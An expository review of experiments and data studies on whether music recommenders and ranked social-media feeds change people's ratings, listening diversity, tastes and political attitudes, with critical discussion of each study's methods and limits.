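The sitcom experiment supports the objection that people changed their answers and not their tastes. A prediction shown after the episode cannot have changed how funny the episode was to watch, yet it moved ratings about as much as one shown before. An older study by Cosley and colleagues, which the 2011 workshop paper discusses, also supports this objection. People re-rated films without watching them again. They gave much the same ratings as before when they saw no prediction, but when the researchers displayed a prediction one point too high or too low, the new ratings moved towards it.

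The prices show that the effect goes beyond politeness towards the experimenter, but not that people enjoyed the songs more. Participants thought the stars came from a system that knew their taste, and even those who had to listen heard only 30 seconds. They could reasonably have taken a high prediction as a hint that the rest of the song was good, or that it would be worth playing many times.

None of these experiments asked people again later without showing them the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues say in their review that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month. For now, the experiments are good evidence that predictions change ratings and spending, but weak evidence that they change taste.

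Even if a recommendation changes only the rating a user gives, and not how much they like the song, it still causes problems for services that collect ratings. The team calls this preference pollution. Users' ratings drift towards the system's predictions, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, and the system then learns from the contaminated ratings.

### Growing to like it

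Recommenders also influence people by playing them songs, with or without a rating. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure alone can make people like something more, which he called the mere exposure effect. Many listeners have probably disliked a song on the radio and then hummed it two weeks later.

Repetition also makes people sick of songs. Daniel Berlyne, another psychologist, suggested that people enjoy a moderate amount of stimulation. A new and complicated piece is too much at first, becomes more pleasant as its patterns grow familiar, and is boring once it holds no surprises. A graph of liking against familiarity then has the shape of an upside-down U. As an invented example, suppose that a listener's liking for a song after *n* plays is

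liking = 3 + 0.4*n* − 0.02*n*²

Liking starts at 3, peaks at 5 after ten plays, and returns to 3 after twenty. A simple tune would peak sooner and a difficult one later.

If Berlyne's theory is right, a recommender that repeats a song can make a listener like it more or less, depending on how familiar the song already is. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, describe the evidence for the theory as mixed, although psychologists widely accept that familiarity matters for musical preference. In their study of electronic music, two groups of listeners tended to prefer the sessions they found more familiar, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.72. These correlations don't establish which came first, because people replay what they like, and a catchy song may feel familiar on first hearing. Measuring the effect of exposure requires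 someone other than the listener to choose what gets played.

### Guided tours of a new genre

Some researchers have tried to lead people towards music they don't yet know, usually with the listeners' agreement. Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* whether it is better to introduce the music gradually. Participants picked 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to explore, then received six batches of 20 recommendations within two weeks.

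For one group, every batch came from the new genre. For the others, the system used a map linking each song to its ten most similar songs to find chains from the person's favourites to the new genre. Each batch moved one step further along these chains. One version of the system chose among the chains at random. Another estimated the probability that each chain would please the listener, updated the estimate after every like or dislike, and mostly followed the chains with high estimates.

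After the last batch, people introduced to the new genre gradually rated their affinity for it at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.94 for those who started with it immediately. They also liked 34% of the songs they heard from the new genre, compared with 12%. Learning from feedback seemed to raise affinity a little more (5.19, compared with 4.58 for the random chains), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

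These effects are enormous, but only 21 people finished the study, six of them in the group that jumped. Some participants worked for the music video company that took part. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the direction of the result is probably right, but its size is unknown. Part of the gap arose because affinity fell in the group that jumped, so people may have been put off by the sudden change as well as won over by the gradual one. A chain that starts from someone's favourites is also likely to enter the new genre at the part most like those favourites. A fan of acoustic ballads who meets country music through its ballads may report a higher affinity for country without any change in taste.

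Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, had a much larger group and a measure that did not depend on what people said. Their 338 participants chose one of 13 genres from a list with the most unfamiliar at the top. Classical was the most popular choice. Each person then received a playlist from the genre, saved to their Spotify account, and could adjust it in later sessions over six weeks. The system ranked songs by

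score = *w* × (fit with the listener) + (1 − *w*) × (fit with the genre)

and the researchers randomly set *w* for the first playlist to 0.8, which favours songs close to the listener's taste, or 0.2, which favours songs typical of the genre. From the second session on, people could change *w* themselves with a slider.

To see whether people's listening had changed, the researchers measured how far the average of each person's most-played Spotify tracks was from the genre's average in energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound. Over the six weeks, this distance shrank by 0.034, on a scale where most people started between 0 and 1. It shrank more for people whose first playlist was typical of the genre. That initial setting also affected where people put the slider a week later, but the effect then faded.

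Every group used the tool, so Liang and Willemsen could not say how much of the overall movement it had caused. The comparison between the two starting playlists is sounder, because people were assigned to them at random. But Spotify's list of most-played tracks is based on plays, and the researchers had asked people to play these playlists. Someone who dutifully listened to Bach for a week would move towards classical music even if they hated it. Consistent with this, people who used Spotify almost every day moved less than people who used it a few times a week, which the researchers attribute to the playlists making up a smaller share of what frequent users heard. Participants also did not become more satisfied with their playlists over the weeks, although they found them more personal and more helpful. The study shows that a starting playlist can influence what people play for several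 weeks, but not that they came to like the genre more.

### Twelve weeks of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues come closest to answering the objection about taste, because they asked people about their attitudes a month after the recommendations had stopped and never showed them a predicted rating. They recruited 110 adults in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the participants listened as usual. For the next four, they heard a new three-minute mix every weekday of short excerpts from four little-known tracks. They then went another four weeks without recommendations.

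The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups of 55, balanced for initial attitudes. One group heard a different kind of electronic music, such as ambient, techno or drum and bass, in each of the 20 sessions. The other heard only trance, a fast, danceable style that fits the popular image of electronic music. The researchers analyzed the 94 people who took part regularly.

To measure openness, the researchers asked whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, and counted the yeses. The share of people with at least three yeses rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. The typical score was already four out of five at the start, which left little room for it to rise. Across all participants, the rise just after the four weeks of recommendations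 was borderline by the researchers' standard for a real effect (*p* = 0.10), and the evidence for a rise was weaker a month later (*p* = 0.16).

The researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort the names of electronic genres together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Scores fell slightly, from mildly positive to nearly neutral, when they should have risen if mere exposure had made people fonder of the music. The test may reveal little about how participants felt about the music, because they were never told the genre of what they were hearing, and a name like "vaporwave" could have meant as little to them at the end as at the beginning.

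The variety of the recommendations had no detectable effect on openness or on the results of the implicit test, but it did affect curiosity. After each session, people could open a playlist of the full tracks for no extra pay. Typically, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. Some opened it even after sessions they had disliked, so opening a playlist doesn't reliably show that someone liked the music.

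The clearest lasting change was in people's beliefs about the genre. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music has a strong presence of acoustic instruments. After four weeks of recommendations, only about half disagreed, and the figure was similar a month later. The trance group, which had heard hardly any acoustic instruments, barely changed their answers. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the music probably caused the difference.

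At the end of the study, participants rated how much they appreciated electronic music and how much they had appreciated it before the study. The average ratings were 3.67 and 3.07 out of 5, respectively. But the second rating relied on memory, and people who think an experience has changed them may misremember how they felt before it.

The study had no comparison group that heard no recommendations, so the small rise in openness could equally have come from answering the same questions six times, a wish to please the researchers, or the arrival of summer, since the study ran from May to July. With such a group, the same design could show whether exposure gave people a lasting taste for the music. The small rise is also weak evidence against larger effects on a real service, because all 20 mixes together lasted an hour, about as much music as the participants played for themselves on an average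 day.

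## Does personalised streaming narrow what people listen to?

Someone who leaves a streaming service playing at work can hear more recommended music in a morning than participants in the electronic music study received in four weeks, and may listen this way for years. Any effect on the range of their listening should therefore be larger than in the study, and easier to find in the services' own records.

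People have worried about this since at least 2011, when the writer Eli Pariser warned of "filter bubbles", in which personalisation shows people an ever smaller range of things they are likely to agree with. Records from Spotify show that the music the service picks for someone is usually less varied in style than the music they pick for themselves. A large experiment with podcasts suggests that personalisation somewhat narrows what people listen to while it is in use. But nearly all of this research measures what people play or follow, and none of it shows that anyone's taste changed.

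### A score for how spread out someone's listening is

Anderson and colleagues, who all worked at Spotify or with it, analysed about 70 billion plays by paying subscribers over 28 days in July 2019. To measure how alike any two songs were, they used word2vec, an algorithm originally designed for text. It learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, which gives words with similar surroundings similar vectors, or lists of numbers. Spotify trained it on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users, to predict a song from its neighbours in the playlist. This gave each song a vector of 40 numbers, and songs that people often put together, such as the Beatles' "Yesterday" and John Lennon's "Imagine", got similar vectors.

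The team then gave each listener a generalist-specialist score, or GS-score. If someone played song *j* a total of *w*ⱼ times, and **s**ⱼ is the song's vector, the centre of their listening is

**μ** = Σ *w*ⱼ **s**ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

and their score is the average similarity between the songs they played and that centre:

GS = Σ *w*ⱼ cos(**s**ⱼ, **μ**) / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance described earlier. A high score means narrow listening. Suppose every folk song has the vector (1, 0) and every jazz song the vector (0, 1). Someone who plays only folk scores 1, someone who plays 80% folk and 20% jazz scores about 0.82, and someone who plays equal amounts of each scores about 0.71. If jazz and folk were more alike, the even mix would score higher, but its entropy would stay the same. Among Spotify's active listeners, scores varied widely around 0.5.

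Each listener then got two scores. One covered "organic" listening, meaning songs they had searched for, saved or played from user-made playlists. The other covered "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and radio stations that an algorithm generates from one song. Programmed listening was narrower for the great majority. The team had expected this, because the algorithms recommend songs similar to those a person has already played, but they found the size of the gap striking. The gap was probably smaller for older people, since subscribers over 45 tended to have narrower organic listening and broader programmed listening than those aged 18 to 24.

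The programmed category also includes playlists that Spotify's human editors compile. A playlist of sad piano music will score as narrow whether a person or a program put it together, so the gap between the two scores isn't purely an effect of personalisation.

### The listeners who broadened

Most people's scores were fairly stable. After the team adjusted for how much people listened, the correlation between a person's scores in July and August 2018 was 0.72, and between July 2018 and July 2019 it was 0.56. Some people did change. In July 2019, those whose listening had become broader over the year got more of their plays from their own playlists and collections, and fewer from radio, the charts and editorial playlists, than those whose listening had become narrower. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people diversify by shifting away from algorithmic listening.

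That is a fair description of the pattern, but it may not mean that the algorithms had been keeping anyone's tastes narrow. If programmed plays are the narrowest part of what someone hears, hearing fewer of them will tend to broaden the total even if the person's tastes haven't changed. The cause could also run the other way. Someone who gets interested in Brazilian music will probably search for it and make playlists of it, which will lower the programmed share of their listening. The team says it does not know whether the effect is causal.

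Whatever the cause, Spotify has a commercial reason to care how broadly people listen. Among the most active users of the free version, the broadest listeners were 35 percentage points more likely than the narrowest to be paying for a subscription a year later. If breadth itself makes people subscribe, a recommender that increases plays now by narrowing listening could cost the company money later. But keen music lovers may be more likely both to listen broadly and to pay.

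The paper also reports a randomised experiment that compared ways of choosing songs for playlists, but it did not test whether recommendations narrow listening. It lasted a week and involved 540,000 users of Spotify's free version who played one of seven playlists, each devoted to a decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each user, Spotify selected 70 to 100 songs from a pool of more than 400, using one of three criteria assigned at random: the songs' popularity, their similarity to the user's past listening ("relevance"), or a neural network's prediction of whether the user would finish each song.

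| Change in ranking | Listeners | Plays | Skips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From popularity to relevance | Broad | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| From popularity to relevance | Narrow | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| From relevance to neural network | Broad | +1.82% | +0.90% |
| From relevance to neural network | Narrow | +1.30% | −9.76% |

The experiment tested how well each ranking worked for broad and narrow listeners, but not whether any ranking made a listener broader or narrower, because the team measured only plays and skips. Picking songs similar to what people already play got more plays from everyone, and most of all from people whose listening was already narrow. A company that judged its recommenders by plays alone would see no reason to offer those people anything else.

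### A randomised test with podcasts

Holtz and colleagues measured diversity in an experiment, though with podcasts instead of songs. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify placed a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the Home page for 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group saw ten podcasts that a neural network picked for each person from their music listening and demographic details. The row disappeared once someone played or followed any podcast.

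Personalisation increased the number of people who played a podcast by 36% and the average number of podcasts played per person by 29%, compared with the control group. Almost all of the increase in plays came from people who would otherwise have played none.

To measure diversity, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of each person's listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime and sport. Average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group among people who played at least one podcast, but 21% higher among all users. The figures differ because someone who plays nothing has an entropy of zero, so drawing new people into podcasts raises the average for the whole group even if each of them listens narrowly.

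Neither number measures narrowing very well. The 21% mostly reflects the recruitment of listeners. The 11.5% comes from comparing different sorts of people, because the personalised row attracted listeners whom the popular podcasts had not, and they may have had narrower interests to begin with. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever row they saw. They could not identify these people directly, so they used each user's age, gender and length of time on Spotify to calculate how likely that user was to be one of them. In this group, personalisation lowered average entropy by 0.070, about as much as in the simpler comparison. This is the study's best evidence that personalisation causes narrowing, provided that age, gender and time on Spotify are enough to separate the groups.

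Another weakness of the measure is that a person's entropy depends heavily on the category tags that creators give a single show, because the people whom the personalised row drew in played only about one and a half podcasts each. Someone who plays one podcast tagged only as comedy has an entropy of 0, but if the same podcast is tagged as both comedy and stories, their entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the drop came from people playing shows with fewer tags, and it could be a large share.

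Listening also became more varied across people. The researchers measured how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average mix, and this variation was 6% higher with personalisation. They call the combination of narrower individuals and a more varied public "Balkanization". Recommenders do not always have this effect. A field experiment in online retail by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found roughly the reverse, with no loss of variety for individual shoppers but less variety in what they bought as a group. In simulations such as those by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommenders often make people more alike too. The results differ partly because of the baseline. The control group in the podcast experiment saw whatever was popular with people like them, which makes people's listening more similar, so almost any personalised list would have made it more varied by comparison.

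### Did the podcast listeners' preferences change?

In the podcast experiment, only the row on the Home page differed between the groups, so a difference in behaviour elsewhere in the app might reflect a shift in preferences. Outside the Home page, the treatment group played 10% more podcasts, and among those who listened to any there, the entropy of that listening was 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that personalised recommendations could affect what people want.

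A more ordinary explanation is that people who discover a show on the Home page usually go back to it through search or their library. They would then be returning to one podcast they like, and the kind of podcast they look for would not have changed.

People's listening after the experiment also counts against a change in preference. The researchers followed both groups until the middle of July, and the differences in the amount and variety of what they played shrank quickly once the experiment ended. Some disappeared. The same was true of podcasts that people found for themselves. In an appendix, the researchers conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations does not affect long-term listening. Spotify gave everybody the personalised row in late May, which would have erased some of the later differences anyway, but neither group had it for the first few weeks after the experiment.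 Two weeks of exposure changed what people played while the recommendations were on the screen, and there is little sign that it changed much else. The experiment was too short to show the effects of years of exposure.

### Repeating songs and playing similar ones

Data from Deezer, a French competitor of Spotify, seem at first to contradict the Spotify findings. *Follow the guides* used a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers in France, about 51 million plays in 2019, and separated the editors' playlists from the algorithms' recommendations. It measured how little people repeated themselves:

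dispersion = number of different songs / number of plays

The researchers measured how much people repeated songs. Someone who never plays a song twice scores 1, and lower scores mean more repetition. The people who relied least on recommendations repeated songs most. Their score, averaged over the hours of the day, was 0.28, compared with 0.38 to 0.41 for three groups who used more recommendations.

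The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variety. Recommendations seem to go with hearing more songs of fewer kinds. For example, someone who plays a personalised stream of 50 different songs by 50 similar indie bands has perfect dispersion but a very narrow GS-score. Someone else might play the same five albums every week, one each of opera, metal, soul, folk and techno, and so have a broad GS-score despite highly repetitive listening.

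The Deezer study also shows why it is risky to count editors and algorithms together, as the Spotify study did. The researchers sorted artists by popularity into four groups with equal numbers of plays, so the top group contained only 73 artists and the bottom group more than 160,000. Algorithms supplied 14% of all plays but only 9% of plays of the top 73 artists. Editors' playlists supplied 8% of plays of the top artists but 5% of plays of the least popular group. This pattern held for every type of listener. A listener who switched from editorial to algorithmic playlists would probably hear the most popular artists less often.

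In the largest group of Deezer subscribers, 62% of the total, a typical member chose 94% of their plays themselves and got 2% from algorithms. Another 11% of subscribers relied mainly on algorithms, which typically supplied 58% of what they heard. Algorithms can therefore have directly changed the listening of only a minority in 2019, though that minority may well be larger now. The researchers suggest the term "filter niches" in place of "filter bubbles", because the effect of recommendations depends so much on how each person uses them.

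### Do broad listeners narrow and narrow ones widen?

*Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a 2025 conference paper, reports opposite changes in different groups of listeners, which an average across all listeners could hide. It measures how unusual a person's combination of genres is, using a network of genres that go together. Over time, people who began with broad tastes heard a narrower and more predictable range of genres, while people who began with narrow tastes heard a somewhat wider range, though mostly within genres near their own. The paper attributes both changes to recommendation algorithms.

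A simpler explanation for at least some of this is regression to the mean, the tendency of any fluctuating measure to move back towards the average after an extreme reading. In the Spotify data, the correlation between scores a year apart is 0.56, so someone who starts out broader than 90% of listeners should, on average, be broader than about 72% of them a year later. Someone broader than only 10% should rise to about 28%. These shifts would happen on a service with no recommender if people's listening varied as much from year to year. To blame the algorithm, one would need to show that similar people who used it less moved back towards the average less. The claim that narrow listeners widen only within neighbouring genres is more interesting, because regression to the mean doesn't obviously predict it.

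How widely people listen also depends on what they want. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) combined a year of Deezer listening data with a survey that asked 4,070 users to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that unfamiliar styles of music intrigued them. The researchers sorted tracks into 128 clusters of similar music and used the first six months of data to establish what each person already knew. In the following week, people who had answered 4 tried about 8.5 new clusters, compared with about 7 for people who had answered 1. People who expressed more interest also listened to more varied music overall. Both links were weak, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.19, so stated curiosity only roughly predicts what people play.

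Curious listeners had broader habits than other people, but the study found no significant difference in how fast their habits were broadening. When people entered a new cluster, they usually began with tracks that were popular but not very typical of it, then moved on to more typical and less popular ones. This pattern could reflect how a taste develops or the order in which the service offers songs. The data cannot show which, because the researchers did not separate the songs people had chosen from those Deezer had recommended.

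### Steering people to playlists

A service can also influence listening through what it features prominently. Max Pachali and Hannes Datta tracked 34,483 Spotify playlists and their daily follower counts from October 2019 to March 2020. According to INFORMS's *New Research* (2025), a press release from the society that published their study, appearing on Spotify's search page increased a playlist's followers by about 1%, and adding a song by a major-label superstar increased them by about 0.5%. Other economists have found that a song gets significantly more plays once it is on a Spotify playlist.

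The study is evidence about people's attention, because the search page brings playlists to their notice. The press release instead presents it as evidence of how streaming has affected people's "listening tastes". The study shows that Spotify can steer people by rearranging its app, and that its own displays attract people about twice as strongly as a famous name does, but both effects are small.

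### Narrower than what?

Comparing recommended songs with self-chosen songs on the same service doesn't show what people would listen to without streaming. The evidence mostly suggests that they listen more widely with it. An earlier study by Datta and others followed people as they took up streaming and found that they listened to more music and to a greater variety of it. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, likewise conclude that online services increase the diversity of what people consume, and count this as evidence against filter bubbles. The effect was much larger for television series. They also found that platforms widen the gap between social groups in how varied their consumption is, and they suspect that technology affects consumption mainly by changing what the market offers.

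A subscription to 50 million songs may greatly broaden what someone listens to, and the recommender may then narrow it a little. Some evidence suggests that recommenders can also broaden listening. Hosanagar and colleagues found that personalised recommendations introduced iTunes users to new artists and gave them more music in common with each other.

*Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) uses an economic model of listeners, Spotify's recommender and record companies to consider what the market would offer if the recommender were different. Schnidman used Spotify listening sessions from 2018 to estimate which features of a song, such as length and tempo, make people play it for at least 30 seconds, and which make the recommender likely to pick it. He then predicted the revenue of 749 songs that reached Spotify's Top 200 and estimated what each had cost to release. The median cost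 was $1.9 million. In the model, a company releases a song only if it expects to earn back the cost.

When Schnidman replaced the recommender with random picks, 248 of the 749 songs no longer covered their costs, and consumer welfare fell by 1.9%. When he replaced it with picks based on popularity alone, only 297 songs remained profitable, and welfare fell by about 5%. He concludes that recommenders have reduced the variety of music but increased the number of songs released and left listeners better off.

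This is a serious argument for personalisation, but the 2% loss comes from songs that companies would never release, because Schnidman calculates welfare by adding up the appeal of all the songs on the market. It doesn't measure how much people would dislike hearing random songs, which might well be more. The units also have no price attached, so nobody can convert the figure into money.

Schnidman's model assumes that listeners' preferences are fixed, so it cannot detect or allow for changes in taste. Schnidman estimated these preferences once, from people who had already been using Spotify, and kept them the same in every scenario. If years of recommendations had given people a taste for what the recommender plays, the model would count satisfying that taste as a benefit of the recommender.

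He does give one example of music changing while preferences apparently did not. Songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, became about 40 seconds shorter on average around the time streaming and recommenders arrived, but he found no significant change in how long people like songs to be. Record companies had a reason to shorten songs even if listeners' preferences stayed the same, because Spotify pays for each play of more than 30 seconds, however long the song is. Someone whose favourite songs have become shorter since 2010 may just be choosing from the songs available.

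The British government commissioned a review of the research after a parliamentary committee heard warnings that algorithms might "homogenise taste". In *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) found very little public research on how recommenders affect listeners, and few large experiments with real users. Computer scientists mostly relied on simulations with limited data, or on private data if they worked for a streaming company. Critics in the humanities and social sciences often had little evidence for their claims, partly because companies had not let them see the data.

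Such studies are still rare, and outside researchers depend on the companies for most of the data. In June 2025, however, Deezer announced a four-year joint laboratory with French public researchers (*Music streaming*, 2025). They will study how people's tastes change over the long term, how far their stated preferences match their listening, and how the service's algorithms affect that listening.

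## Do ranked feeds change political and social attitudes?

Political researchers have gone further than music researchers by randomly changing the feeds of thousands of people and then asking them about their views. Most of the experiments compare an algorithmic feed, which ranks posts by the user's predicted response, with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

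The two best-known results seem to conflict. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right on X in 2023, but switching it off on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The difference between switching on and switching off may explain much of the conflict, though there are other possible reasons.

### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment from July to September 2023, when X let users choose between two tabs. "For you" was the algorithmic feed, which also included posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and "Following" was the chronological one. The 4,965 Americans who completed the study used X at least several times a month; 46% were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person a tab, paid them a few dollars to stick to it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed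 them.

This produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. Those who kept their original feed served as the control groups.

| Answer or behaviour after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off | Effect |
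| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 | +0.9 |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 | 23.4 | 22.4 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 | 41.0 | 40.2 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 | 80.5 | 78.9 | −1.6 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | +3.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 | +0.2 |

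The first row is an average score out of 100 for how far people prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of people. (Small mismatches come from rounding.)

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are larger than chance would normally produce, but their sizes are uncertain. The effect on opinions of Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. Switching the algorithm on moved an index combining all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they slightly understate the effect on people who kept to their assigned feed.

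The algorithm did not detectably change which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers combined the two into one measure, and the estimated effect on it was almost exactly zero. People could evidently come to see the investigations into Donald Trump as illegitimate without becoming Republicans or disliking Democrats more.

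Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the shift in opinion, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they were more receptive to conservative messages. The feed data fit this explanation, because the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose opinions barely changed, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The second group's opinions shifted more even though their feeds changed less, which suggests that something besides the amount of conservative content mattered, perhaps who posted it.

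An opinion about a criminal investigation also isn't quite a value, though how people rank policy priorities is closer to one. The researchers surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so the answers don't show how long the new opinions would have lasted without the algorithm.

### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Among people who gave up the algorithmic feed, the combined index rose by 0.02 standard deviations. It should have fallen by about 0.12 if switching the algorithm off simply undid the effect of switching it on. The published p-value implies a margin of error of less than 0.05 either way, so chance is a poor explanation of the asymmetry.

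Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. News outlets wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched the algorithm on saw more posts from activists and began to follow some of them, mainly conservative ones. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If they went back to the "Following" tab, they would keep seeing much of what the algorithm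 had introduced.

People who had used the algorithm before the study would already have gone through this, and switching it off did not lead them to unfollow anyone in particular. Their opinions also fit the explanation. After seven weeks, people who had newly switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along (40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky, for example). If the similarity is not a coincidence, the effect levels off within weeks rather than building for years.

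The main weakness of this explanation is that the share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, while opinions of Zelensky moved twice as far. Some people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them, but recommended posts from accounts that people never followed probably also contributed to the change in opinion. The researchers also never turned the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people, which would have directly tested whether the effect persists.

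Some separate evidence suggests that people absorb what newly followed accounts post. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 US elections that assigned participants to particular online creators and rewarded some of them for doing well in quizzes about the videos. In later surveys, which offered no reward for right answers, those participants were about 40 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer several questions about the creators' content correctly. Only 8% of the control group did. People who follow an account without being paid to watch it would probably remember less.

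Two other explanations of the asymmetry are still possible. People may keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever their feed shows them afterwards, which would make the change closer to a true preference shift than the researchers' explanation requires. Alternatively, people who had avoided the algorithm may react differently from the rest. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

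### Does this explain the Facebook and Instagram result?

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, for three months around the 2020 US election. The research team's own summary, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained 15% more political content than the algorithmic one, 69% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. But the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

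The Meta researchers had only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either, so the two studies agree where they tested the same thing. When the Meta results appeared, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, similarly objected that thousands of users had already joined enormous groups by the autumn of 2020, and that posts from those groups would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

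Experiments that cut people off from Facebook give some support to this view, because leaving the platform also removes the accounts and groups that a chronological feed would keep. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose news from their friends and gain free time, which could explain the changes in attitude instead.

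Another of the Meta experiments counts somewhat against the explanation that followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence. For part of the 2020 campaign, researchers reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups on Facebook. If the explanation were right, this should have weakened the algorithm's influence. But according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, the change had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates or belief in false claims. However, it did not remove those sources completely, and many were presumably friends and relatives whom people had not found through an algorithm.

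The studies also measured different outcomes. Much of the Meta research measured polarisation, which did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on. The opinions that shifted on X were about policy priorities and events in the news, where people's views are probably less fixed. A Facebook experiment that switched the algorithm on might therefore also have found no effect on polarisation.

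The control group may not have had a normal feed throughout the Meta experiment. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes. Their objection mainly concerns the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. The changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, but that is speculation.

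The asymmetry makes the X and Facebook results compatible, but it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier effect that persisted after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues say researchers still need to run experiments in which people on other platforms switch an algorithm on.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Algorithmic and chronological feeds differ in many ways. In their re-ranking experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. They had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

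After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension altered participants' feeds for a week in July or August 2024. For one group, it pushed hostile posts far down the page, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For another, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised the number by 23%. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

The researchers measured feelings towards the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects are only just statistically distinguishable from zero. Together they are more convincing than either would be alone, because they point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts make people feel colder towards the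 other party.

People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more hostile posts reported more, by about four or five points out of 100. These differences in mood had disappeared by the final survey, but the differences in feelings towards the other party remained. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

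The researchers compare the shift of about two degrees to three years' growth in hostility between American parties. This is a useful guide to the size of the shift, but it doesn't show that a week of gentler posts reverses that growth.

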